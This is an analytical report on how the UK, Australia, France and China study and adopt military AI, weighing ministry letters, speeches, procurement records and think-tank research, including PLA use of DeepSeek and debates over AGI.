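The assessment of adversaries is close to ordinary intelligence work. Analysts would ask which AI systems another country's forces have, how those forces plan to fight with them and what they will probably have in a few years. Defence Intelligence is the obvious body to write the assessment, though the signatories did not name one. If Defence Intelligence writes it, the British rules on probability and confidence should apply to its judgements.

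The frontier brief is more ambitious because it combines knowledge that different people hold. Suppose analysts learn that a rival navy has software that finds submarines from faint sounds. To judge how much this matters, an admiral needs to know whether the best available models could do it better, whether British submarines already face something similar, and whether British ships already use something similar. Engineers, intelligence analysts and naval officers would each have part of the answer, at different levels of secrecy. A brief that combined those parts would also supply some of the comparison that Dear found missing.

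The deterrence assessment covers a question that the UK Ministry of Defence had already raised in its 2022 strategy. Deterrence works by convincing an adversary that an attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. The ministry wrote that AI could weaken deterrence by encouraging escalation at machine speed, so that a crisis got out of control before leaders could intervene. It also wrote that AI might reduce the risk of miscalculation through better modelling and better-informed decisions. It promised to study AI's effects on cyber, space and nuclear matters together, and to keep nuclear weapons under human political control in all circumstances. Four years later, its leaders promised an assessment again. The earlier study may have gone out of date, or the ministry may never have finished it, and the public record doesn't show which.

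The signatories did not name an author, a deadline or a reader for any of the three documents, or promise to publish them. They did say they would later set out "what we will do, by when". Until they do, the letter is good evidence that the ministry's leaders want this analysis, but weak evidence that it exists. The Defence Committee could test the promises without seeing anything secret by asking whether each document exists, who receives it and when it was last updated.

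### From time horizons to "capabilities"

The letter's signatories also told staff that AI model capabilities were "now doubling every four months". On the same day, Knighton (2026) said in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* that the time horizon was doubling every four or five months, apparently on cyber tasks (the official transcript has "cyber stability trends"). The figures are similar, so the letter's probably comes from research on time horizons too. If so, a narrow technical finding had become a claim about AI capabilities in general by the time senior leaders repeated it.

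A time horizon can double, for instance from tasks that take a person four hours to tasks that take eight. But capability in general has no unit, so whether it has doubled depends on what the speaker chooses to measure. Knighton's speech also cited scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by academics. He said the best models scored about 9 per cent when it came out in January 2025, and almost 60 per cent in June 2026. Those scores doubled about every six months on average, but they can't double again because the maximum is 100 per cent.

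The letter's change of wording left out the kind of task and the success rate, which an officer would need to know. A planner who reads that capabilities double every four months might expect a logistics tool bought in June to have a successor twice as good in October. Progress on cyber tasks doesn't guarantee that, and the planner can't tell from the letter how often the new tool would fail.

The letter also reduces "four or five months" to four. The difference matters to a force that plans equipment years ahead, because over two years a time horizon grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months, but only about 28-fold if it doubles every five.

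Knighton made a different mistake with the chart he showed. He told his audience that "the length of time it takes AI to complete tasks autonomously is dramatically reducing". That describes how fast a model works, which time horizons do not measure. Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | Longest tasks it completes half the time, in human time | Time the model itself takes |
|---|---|---|
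| A | 1 hour | 4 minutes |
| B | 1 hour | 2 minutes |
| C | 8 hours | 40 minutes |

Model B is twice as fast as Model A but has the same time horizon. Model C has a time horizon eight times as long as A's and takes ten times as long to finish its longest tasks. An air defence crew with seconds to react would care most about speed. For someone worried about a long cyber intrusion with no human guidance, the time horizon matters more, and by that measure C is the most dangerous of the three, even though it takes longest to finish.

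Knighton used the term correctly in his next sentence, so this may have been a slip of the tongue. The transcript has other obvious errors, and he told the audience he was no expert on the science. His main point was sound, because the length of the tasks that models can complete has been growing quickly.

The signatories preserved the meaning of another forecast better, because they distinguished the time AI takes from the time people take. They wrote that, according to some predictions, AI would by the end of 2027 complete in hours tasks that take software engineers weeks. This forecast also fits the trend. If, for illustration, a model had a time horizon of 16 hours in June 2026 and the trend continued, 18 months of doubling every four months would bring it to about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. Doubling every five months would bring it to about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

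These errors matter more for some decisions than for others. Knighton's case for adopting AI faster hardly depends on the definition of a time horizon. He argued that today's tools could transform warfare even if progress stopped, and he set aside the dispute over forecasts, though he admitted to being "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters". But an officer deciding how long a model may work unsupervised needs to know the time horizon's exact definition and success rate.

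Knighton has one regular source of technical advice, a monthly session with the ministry's chief scientific adviser. For policy papers written at lower levels, the ministry relies on individuals to catch errors that AI introduces. It disclosed this in reply to a Freedom of Information request, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). If a chatbot summarised a study of time horizons and confused the two kinds of time, the staff member who used it would have to notice the error. There is no sign that this happened with the letter, but without a central record it would be hard to find out how often it happens elsewhere.

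### The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

Knighton announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, in the same speech. The taskforce, which reports directly to him, can recruit outside the standard process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. This partly meets what the Defence Committee wanted, since the Chief of the Defence Staff now personally oversees a body that can get AI into service.

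The taskforce has four jobs. It is building systems that process large amounts of intelligence and support predictions. It is also assembling a live picture of the radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals around a force, including enemy jamming. It intends to have several AI agents help write operational plans at the Permanent Joint Headquarters. And it wants swarms of uncrewed vehicles that use AI to work together, because Knighton thinks current forces can't produce enough mass against an enemy that uses AI.

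Knighton conceded that most of these problems might not sound difficult to software engineers, and said the ministry had not solved them "despite knowing that the technology exists". The taskforce is therefore mainly a way to fix slow administration. It may learn a good deal about how AI behaves in a headquarters or at sea, but its job is to deliver equipment, and its stated purpose does not include discovering what frontier models can do. Knighton mentioned an early success, faster delivery of models that detect things underwater, but gave no figures.

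His account, given 17 months after the committee's criticism, also supports it. He described promising projects, including a trial of AI agents with soldiers in Estonia and software that cut some tasks for military intelligence analysts from weeks to hours. But he called such uses "small scale and to some extent experimental". He is more credible on this than the companies because he acknowledged these limits despite having every reason to make his own organisation look good.

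An expert advisory group will support the taskforce and the rest of the ministry. Knighton said it would include specialists in frontier technology, ethics and operations, and that Jade Leung, the Prime Minister's AI adviser, was helping to set it up. Such a group could correct misreadings like the one about the chart before they appear in a speech or policy. But Knighton described its role as helping the ministry build and expand its use of AI, and he named no members. It will matter a lot whether the group also reviews the three promised assessments, because few people in government know the models well.

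The politicians behind the plan have changed since June. Andy Burnham was Prime Minister by late August. By December, Healey had become Chancellor of the Exchequer and Wes Streeting was Defence Secretary, according to the Cabinet Office press release *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The release describes Taskforce RAID as leading efforts to bring AI into the ministry quickly, so the taskforce has continued under the new ministers. Knighton had said that the ministry would publish a "refreshed strategic approach to AI" later in 2026, which would be the natural place to set out who is responsible for the three assessments and when they are due.

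### What the budget can and can't show

The United Kingdom's new Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The Cabinet Office puts total spending on the armed forces at £298 billion over four years. If the two periods roughly match, autonomous systems receive at most about 2 per cent of the total. That share is not for AI alone, because the money can pay for drones and boats as well as software.

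In December 2026 the UK government awarded the first two contracts under a £180 million scheme to buy research and development from British AI companies. One went to Arondite, which will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, including on the front line. The other went to Doubleword, which works on cheaper computing for government and has no particular link to defence.

In another programme, up to 12 British companies will train drone-swarm models on data from the war in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* describes a database with more than 6 million detections of tanks, artillery, infantry and other objects. Developers also use the database to evaluate models, for example by measuring how often one mistakes a lorry for a tank. Such tests are useful for drones but show little about what the most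 capable general-purpose models can do.

Spending figures are therefore decent evidence of AI adoption but almost useless as evidence of study. Suppose 30 people wrote the ministry's three assessments, at a full cost of £150,000 per person per year. The team would cost £4.5 million a year, less than one ten-thousandth of annual spending on the armed forces. A team that size could change what ministers believe about AI without appearing in any published budget.

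### Access to the best models

Analysts also need access to the models they write about, and most of the leading ones are American. The signatories of the June letter promised to work with the US government to help Britain get access, and aimed to make frontier models available on the ministry's networks at every level of secrecy. They also wanted to explore with the AI Security Institute how to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". That goes beyond assessment and adoption because it would let the ministry check a supplier's claims itself.

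War on the Rocks argues that British access, including government evaluators' access for testing, currently rests on trust and goodwill. Some British policymakers also fear a "kill switch" that would let a foreign company or government cut off a system British forces depend on. A fighting unit could then find that a tool stops working in a crisis. The loss would be less visible for analysts, who could still write a brief on frontier AI but would have to rely on what companies publish and what allies tell them, much as the French cyber agency ANSSI did with Anthropic's Mythos.

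Burnham's government has responded with partnerships. On 24 August Burnham signed the agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's data, and on 22 September he announced work with the United States on AI and autonomy. The American partnership may bring better access to models, but it deepens Britain's dependence on the United States, which worries critics.

Australia has the same problem and handles it through its signals intelligence agency. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the department relies on the Australian Signals Directorate to broker its access to frontier models, as iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption* reports. The directorate is also Australia's cyber defence agency, so it may see both what the best models can do and how attackers use them, which could improve its assessments. However,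 the arrangement means the defence department controls its supply of models only indirectly.

Crozier thinks the department can get excellent results from a good open model, which anyone can download and run, if engineers build the right software around it. He may well be right about everyday uses. But analysts can't discover the limits of a frontier model by testing a weaker one, so open models help the department more with adopting AI than with studying it.

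Australia has also put one person in charge of AI, which the British strategy of 2022 did not do. The head of the department and the Chief of the Defence Force appointed Crozier directly, and he also runs the department's information technology. In his first three months, he and his colleagues interviewed more than 60 people in the department who were working with AI, and he said they now had a comprehensive picture of its AI projects. Nobody seems to have had a full inventory before, since they compiled this one so early. He also described an "absolute acceleration" in adoption over those three months, but this is his own judgement.

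### France's agency, its coordinator and a legal designation

France created a single agency for defence AI, known by its French initials AMIAD, in May 2024. It reports directly to the armed forces minister, so a report from its engineers passes through fewer layers than one from Britain's Defence AI Centre did in 2022. But AMIAD's main purpose is to build AI for the armed forces, so reporting directly to the minister doesn't necessarily mean that the minister receives assessments of frontier models.

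The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the Prime Minister, coordinates work across the government. It includes ANSSI and helps to steer INESIA, the French institute for evaluating AI. Because it sits above the ministries, it is better placed than AMIAD to combine findings about cyber attacks, foreign armies and civilian models.

In 2026 France also designated defence AI as an essential security interest. Governments in the European Union normally have to open large public contracts to bidders from all member states, but Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state take the measures it considers necessary to protect such interests where they concern the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. It also lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm those interests. A French ministry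 that relied on the article could therefore choose a French supplier without an EU-wide competition, and keep the details secret.

Measures taken under the exception must not distort competition in products that are not specifically military, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets the exception narrowly. Missile guidance software would qualify easily. A general-purpose model that helps soldiers write emails would be much harder to justify, even if it also analysed intelligence. Because so much AI has both civilian and military uses, a designation can't settle every case in advance. The designation is evidence of how France wants to buy AI, but it doesn't indicate how well French officials understand the technology.

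### Study and adoption side by side

The table compares the British and Australian arrangements. Its last column separates evidence that a ministry studies advanced AI from evidence that it uses AI or plans to use it. Where the British documents give no budget for a body, the ministry funds it from general spending.

| Body or document | Superior | Task | Budget | Does it publish? | Evidence of |
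|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Defence AI and Autonomy Unit | Second permanent secretary (2022) | AI policy, ethics and limits on risk | No separate figure in the 2022 strategy | Policy, through the ministry | Adoption |
| UK Defence AI Centre | Ministry's digital organisation (2022) | Research, technical advice and shared tools | No separate figure in the 2022 strategy | Yes, including a guide to possible uses of AI | Mostly adoption |
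| UK Taskforce RAID | Chief of the Defence Staff | Intelligence processing, signals picture, planning and drone swarms | No figure in the letter or speech | No promise to publish | Adoption |
| UK expert advisory group | Not stated; supports the taskforce and the ministry | Advice on building and expanding AI | No figure in the speech | No promise to publish | Adoption |
| UK assessments of adversary AI and of deterrence | No owner named | Judgements about rivals and about strategy | No figure in the letter | No promise to publish | Study, so far only promised |
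| UK brief on frontier AI | No owner named | Comparison of frontier models, adversaries and allies | No figure in the letter | No promise to publish | Study, so far only promised |
| Australian chief AI officer | Secretary of the department and Chief of the Defence Force | Coherent use of AI in war and administration | Within the defence department's spending | Answers questions in parliament | Adoption |

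## What can be inferred about China and Russia

Foreign analysts study the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, through material that Chinese officers, officials and companies make public, mainly journal articles, purchase notices, patents and speeches. Nobody outside the Chinese state can expect the PLA to say whether it has a brief on frontier AI, a question British MPs can put to their Ministry of Defence. The public material is plentiful, but analysts can learn much more from it about what the PLA wants to buy than about what its leaders think of advanced AI.

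### Four methods and their typical errors

Chinese officers, engineers and academics discuss military AI in specialist journals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied these journals because high-level plans are a poor guide to what happens in practice. Its researchers began with 58 articles from 2016 to 2020. The usual mistake with this method is to treat an author's opinion as doctrine. For example, a naval academy lecturer who writes that AI should command submarines may be describing a policy, arguing for one or trying to win funding.

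Other analysts count purchase notices. The PLA runs a public website where it asks companies for bids and later names the winners. A notice has a date, a buyer and often a price, so it is firmer evidence than an opinion. However, analysts can easily mistake a tender for a working system. In November 2024, for example, the PLA asked for robot dogs that would use AI to scout together and clear explosives. In a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reviewed Chinese papers, patents and tenders but could not find out whether anyone had supplied the robot dogs.

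A third method is to trace who employs an author or owns a company. Analysts who use it often judge individual researchers by their institution. Suppose a university with 3,000 researchers wins five military contracts, and ten people work on each. At most 50 of its researchers, fewer than 2 per cent, do this military work, so a foreign laboratory that treats all 3,000 as military scientists will be wrong about nearly all of them. Analysts can also miss real ties, because Chinese companies often hide who owns them.

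Official statements need interpretation too, and the usual mistake is to read a slogan as a plan. Chinese statements about AI can also be hard to translate, because the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "general-purpose AI", which describes today's chatbots, or AGI.

### The Chinese bodies

The Academy of Military Science is the PLA body most likely to study how AI will change war. According to Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), the PLA reformed the academy and told it to combine new technologies with new ideas about how to fight. A separate Science and Technology Commission promotes innovation and answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Chinese leaders' goal is "intelligentisation", the use of AI and related technologies in war. As of mid-2024 the PLA had published no official guidance on what this means for operations, and Bresnick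 thinks the definitions are vague on purpose.

China has two kinds of defence university. The PLA runs some, such as the National University of Defense Technology. The industry ministry oversees seven public universities with close military links, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. Staff at both kinds publish papers and apply for patents. Reuters found 35 patent applications from these universities over two years that mentioned the A100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and 15 that mentioned an alternative from the Chinese company Huawei.

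The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, addresses the general public, unlike the military academies. In 2023 it listed leaks, cyber attacks, manipulated data and effects on the economy and armed forces among the dangers of AI (Cai, *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*). In July 2025 it warned on WeChat that misuse could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused*, 2025). Like the Five Eyes statement, these warnings are appeals to take more care. They are good evidence of what the ministry wants citizens to worry about, but weak evidence of what its analysts tell the leadership.

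Publications from a think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), may come closer to the analysts' own views. *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood, 2011) reports that the Open Source Center, an American intelligence body, described CICIR as affiliated with "China's top intelligence agency", a link that Chinese media rarely mention. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP also places CICIR under the Ministry of State Security, so the claim doesn't rest on American sources alone. In January 2024 CICIR named American restrictions on high technology among the year's "prominent risks" to the world. A CICIR paper is a clue to what Chinese intelligence analysts discuss, but it doesn't necessarily represent the ministry's position.

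### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the largest public study of Chinese military AI suppliers. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian research and industry to military needs. To learn which organisations sell AI to the PLA, the three CSET researchers used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, then checked some of the models' output by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes drones, virtual reality and logistics systems.

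The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them into three groups. They called any company a "nontraditional vendor" if it did not describe itself as state-owned. The number of state-owned companies below comes from subtracting the other two groups from the total.

| Type of supplier | Number | Total stated value | Average contract with a stated value |
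|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state-owned companies, which made up about 12 per cent of the suppliers, received about 63 per cent of the stated contract value. The state electronics group CETC alone won 90 contracts. Of the 15 organisations with the most awards, 11 were state companies or research institutions with established defence links.

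Newcomers probably play a smaller role than the public notices suggest, because the notices leave out classified contracts and the PLA has more reason to advertise openly when it wants bids from companies it doesn't already know. The label "nontraditional" also makes some vendors sound more independent of the state than they are. The vendor with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build state surveillance systems, and iFlytek executives were among those behind its new owners. McFaul and colleagues say that many companies in this group almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

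Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, nearly the same as state companies at 63 per cent. McFaul and colleagues say this challenges the idea that state companies face little competition. However, each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so a small company that regularly came fifth would not appear in the data. The true success rates must therefore be lower, and may differ more between the groups.

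The study is also evidence that military work reaches ordinary universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts. Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known centres of AI research, won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Nankai University won three, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their military links, had rated it "low risk". These awards show that some staff at each university work for the PLA, but they don't show how many.

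Purchases were growing. The number of awards rose by about 20 per cent, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 per cent. The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million over two years, which is small for a major power and roughly 0.1 per cent of Chinese military spending, but secret programmes could be many times larger.

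### What Chinese experts doubted

Bresnick's 2024 study examined the obstacles that Chinese experts saw to military AI. He read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote only 20 of those 59, so the study is not mainly an account of Chinese officers' doubts, though it is sometimes taken as one. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, academics outside the PLA wrote 12, and the other 11 came from other institutions or gave no affiliation.

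Most of these authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers at a Tsinghua laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration. Many worried about training data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has few records of real combat to train systems on, and its exercises are milder than war. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy added that the armed forces still kept some data on paper.

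The authors also distrusted the technology itself. They called current AI "weak", meaning it suited narrow tasks with clear limits. They worried that commanders could not understand why a system produced a given result, that an enemy could fool it with altered images, and that errors in early warning or nuclear command could start or widen a war. At least one feared that people might not be able to control AI systems completely. Even so, they generally wanted China to develop military AI, because they saw it as the best chance of overtaking stronger rivals.

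Bresnick assumes that the Chinese experts he studied had little reason to mislead, since they were writing for other Chinese experts. That is plausible, but an expert who wants a bigger budget for sensors has a reason to call China's sensors poor. Censorship may also have removed other complaints. Because criticising the PLA is risky, Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacks it. That inference can be wrong, because people also recommend more of what already works. He does not claim that these experts influence the PLA.

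Almost all the articles in the study also appeared before ChatGPT, so their doubts concern systems for recognising targets or combining radar data, not the general-purpose models that Chinese companies now make. The articles are useful evidence that Chinese experts argued about safety and reliability, but they can't show what PLA officers think of frontier AI in 2026.

### What the PLA asks for, and DeepSeek

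In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used requests for proposals, rather than contract awards, to study what the PLA hoped to get. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large share of them by hand. PLA units wanted software that helps commanders make decisions, finds ships and submarines, tracks faces and makes deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

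Several units wanted to forecast unrest or political tension from news, social media and business data. Probasco and colleagues warn that this could complicate crisis management. A government trying to calm a crisis would need to consider how both Chinese software and Chinese officials might interpret its public statements.

Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA was experimenting. They did not count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The original requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers can't check its quotations without help from Probasco's team.

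DeepSeek's models entered this market in 2025. In March, the FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cited a newspaper report that the PLA had begun to use them for non-combat duties. By October, Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, had found dozens of PLA notices from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek. These were a tiny share of the notices on a website that, by their account, posts around 25,000 a day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen.

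These counts do not fully confirm each other, since the analysts searched the same website. Reuters also had an early copy of Cheung and Lau's report, as the Taipei Times (2025) notes, and could not verify all the tenders behind it.

The requests show what units hoped a language model could do. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions, draft documents and analyse flight paths. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". If someone built that range, the unit could use it to learn how well a model breaks into networks. This request is the closest thing in these notices to a study of what advanced AI can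 do, and it would look like an ordinary purchase.

Contracts are weak evidence that such tools work. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, won one of the PLA's biggest contracts for DeepSeek tools. In February 2026 the PLA barred the company from military procurement for a year because it had submitted false bidding documents.

Claims in research papers need the same caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison looks odd because the human team would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds. Another Chinese paper put DeepSeek's size at about one-eighth of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the figure must rest on an estimate.

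PLA researchers also criticised DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who thought the R1 model too large for small drones. They preferred V3, which they considered more compact, but thought it chose targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions are the same size. The mistake may be in the academy's paper or in the English summary, but it is a good reason not to treat an article from a military academy as the considered view of the armed forces. Other defence researchers complained of small test samples and results that they could not reproduce on a strained network. These criticisms are sensible and suggest that at least some people near the PLA test models seriously.

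### Does Beijing take AGI seriously?

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese leaders want AGI or mainly want useful AI in factories, offices and weapons. The strongest evidence that they want AGI is a change in official language. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that in 2017, the year of China's national AI plan, readers could safely take *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean general-purpose AI. The phrase returned in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, which lists it separately from general-purpose large models, and this suggests that the planners meant more than better chatbots.

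The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) connects the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which spreads AI through the economy, with control of general intelligence, and treats the two aims as supporting each other. On this view, a policy focused on applications is not evidence against an interest in AGI. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because a factory chatbot and an AGI laboratory would both count as evidence for it.

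The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first, and that the story of a race comes largely from American companies and officials. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* also finds official Chinese statements more cautious than the American debate. A large state-affiliated think tank provides better evidence of Chinese priorities. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

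The disagreement is partly about what counts as AGI research. CSET points out that China invests in several possible routes to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI. Brookings treats robots and self-driving cars as practical applications in which China has an advantage, so either side could cite the same humanoid robot as evidence.

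*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, offers the most careful judgement of the year. It concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. This fits both the new wording of the Five-Year Plan and the think tank's low ranking, since a government can plan for AGI without expecting it soon or racing to build it first.

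Very little of this evidence concerns the security bodies. The plans come from civilian authorities, and commercial companies build China's best models. One partial exception is a 2025 report on AI safety by a research academy for information technology. Someone from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, co-wrote it, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. This shows contact between the police ministry and civilian experts on AI risk, but not what the police think about AGI.

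When it buys AI, the PLA clearly cares about applications. In its procurement notices it asks for translation, target recognition and drone control, often within months. But purchases are as poor a guide to what agencies study in China as in Britain, and the PLA's notices would look the same whether or not its strategists took AGI seriously. The open evidence shows clearly what the PLA wants to buy, but almost nothing about what its strategists, or those of the Ministry of State Security, expect from AGI.

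### American claims and the open evidence

US government statements about Chinese agencies are assessments by China's main rival in AI. In 2025 a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The Pentagon declined to comment on the PLA's use of AI, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

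Open sources support part of this claim, showing that PLA units have asked for DeepSeek tools and contractors have won the work. This doesn't establish that DeepSeek helped willingly, or at all, because anyone can download its models. A contractor in Shanxi could build a military tool from one without telling the company. American officials may have secret evidence of direct help, but outsiders can't assume that they do.

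Nvidia disputes a related claim, that American chips help the PLA. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on them. McFaul and Bresnick respond by citing PLA requests for such chips. In one from May 2025, a PLA laboratory sought 16 Nvidia H100s, which are under US export controls, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models. The request is good evidence that the laboratory wanted the chips, but not that it got them. Sixteen would be enough to run models of that size, but far too few to train a frontier model. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and McFaul and Bresnick want tighter limits on Chinese access.

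The open research also has an American slant. CSET, the Jamestown Foundation, the FDD and CNAS are all in Washington, and much of their work ends in advice to American policymakers. CNAS, for example, recommends that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Their questions follow American concerns, so they ask how Chinese AI might threaten American ships and satellites more often than how Chinese officials assess the risks of AI for themselves. This slant doesn't make their data wrong, and the CSET researchers are unusually frank about what their notices can't show.

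### Russia

None of these studies covers Russia, and their figures can't be used in place of Russian ones. The CSET researchers could count Chinese purchases because the PLA advertised thousands of them in one place. To make a fair comparison, an analyst would need a similar number of Russian military tenders, with dates, prices and winners.

The Ukrainian report that Russian operators used AI to sift stolen data is evidence of use, though it comes from a country at war with Russia. It doesn't show whether anyone in Moscow assesses frontier models or expects AGI. Russia's links with China are just as hard to interpret. Harbin Engineering University, one of the Seven Sons, lists a joint laboratory with Russia for polar technology. McFaul and colleagues found no award to that laboratory among their 2,857 notices, though an analyst who traced affiliations might take it for military cooperation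 on AI.

These sources include thousands of documents on China but only one wartime accusation about Russia. That gap reflects where American researchers looked and what the PLA chose to publish, so it is not evidence that Russian agencies study advanced AI less than Chinese agencies do.

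## Commissioned studies, scenarios and crisis exercises

No government has records of a crisis between two states that both had AGI, or of an airport whose AI cameras an enemy had secretly corrupted. To prepare for such events, officials can pay researchers to work out which questions matter, write scenarios, or run exercises in which participants must decide what to do. These methods give officials better questions and some practice, but they don't provide data about the future.

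### What two British ministries asked RAND

In March 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence's AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned a study from RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute. The two departments wanted to know what strategic risks and opportunities military AI creates, meaning its effects on alliances, deterrence and the balance of power. Most earlier research had dealt with battlefield tactics or civilian subjects such as AI safety.

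Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) had four weeks for their study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. They selected about 200 sources from a list of 1,500 and interviewed 54 people from governments, the United Nations, NATO, companies and universities. They also revised their framework in consultation with the two ministries, which probably made it more useful to officials but means the study is not an independent check on what those officials already thought.

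The researchers used the British strategy's definition of AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" and compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine. On this view, asking whether AI favours attackers or defenders makes as little sense as asking the same about electricity. Software that spots tanks in photographs may help a defender, while software that guides a drone swarm helps an attacker.

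Black and colleagues therefore offered a way to sort AI's effects instead of an overall verdict. They looked at the international system, how intensely states compete within it, and each state's chance of gaining an advantage. They split that chance into "potential", a state's raw strengths, and "propensity", its ability to turn them into results. A country with excellent AI companies and a defence ministry that can't buy from them has high potential and low propensity. The Defence Committee said something similar about Britain a few months later.

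They declined to predict how the technology would develop, because such predictions "are likely to be wrong", and named deep uncertainty as one of their most important findings. They still prioritised several risks, including deepfakes that mislead leaders in a crisis, terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, and damage to nuclear stability. They advised Britain to adopt AI faster, make it harder for adversaries to do the same, and agree confidence-building measures with allies and with competitors such as China. The last two aims may conflict, since a state trying to slow a rival's programme will struggle to persuade that rival to be open about it.

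On its web page for the study *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024), the UK government promised follow-on work. In June 2026 the defence ministry's leaders were still promising assessments of adversaries' AI, frontier AI and deterrence.

### Does AGI still crowd out other subjects?

Black and colleagues warned that debate about military AI too often concentrated on AGI and lethal autonomous weapons. They thought analysts neglected duller uses, such as logistics and personnel management, and the indirect effects that might matter most in the long run. They called AGI "largely theoretical at this point", but listed its possible arrival among the most pressing risks and thought governments could deal with near and distant dangers at the same time.

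Negele and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AGI had moved from speculation to the centre of political debate. They also found that European strategies did not match what was at stake, and they asked the President of the European Commission to order a report on how to prepare. Politicians can evidently talk about AGI a great deal while their officials do little work on it, so more debate does not necessarily mean that the crowding has got worse.

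The British letter of June 2026 was mostly about adoption, which suggests that AGI hasn't displaced ordinary military AI as a concern in ministries. The two subjects have also become harder to separate, because a general-purpose model that finds software flaws is both a step towards more general AI and an immediate problem for anyone who runs a network.

The other half of the warning has held up better. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026), the study's lead author still describes a narrow focus on tactics and autonomous weapons as typical, and he now treats an escalating race for AGI as a strategic risk in its own right. According to the summary of Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, researchers are still only beginning to understand how AI will change war. There are signs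 of a wider debate, such as a Chatham House paper (2026) on defence investment and AI companies' growing ties to national security.

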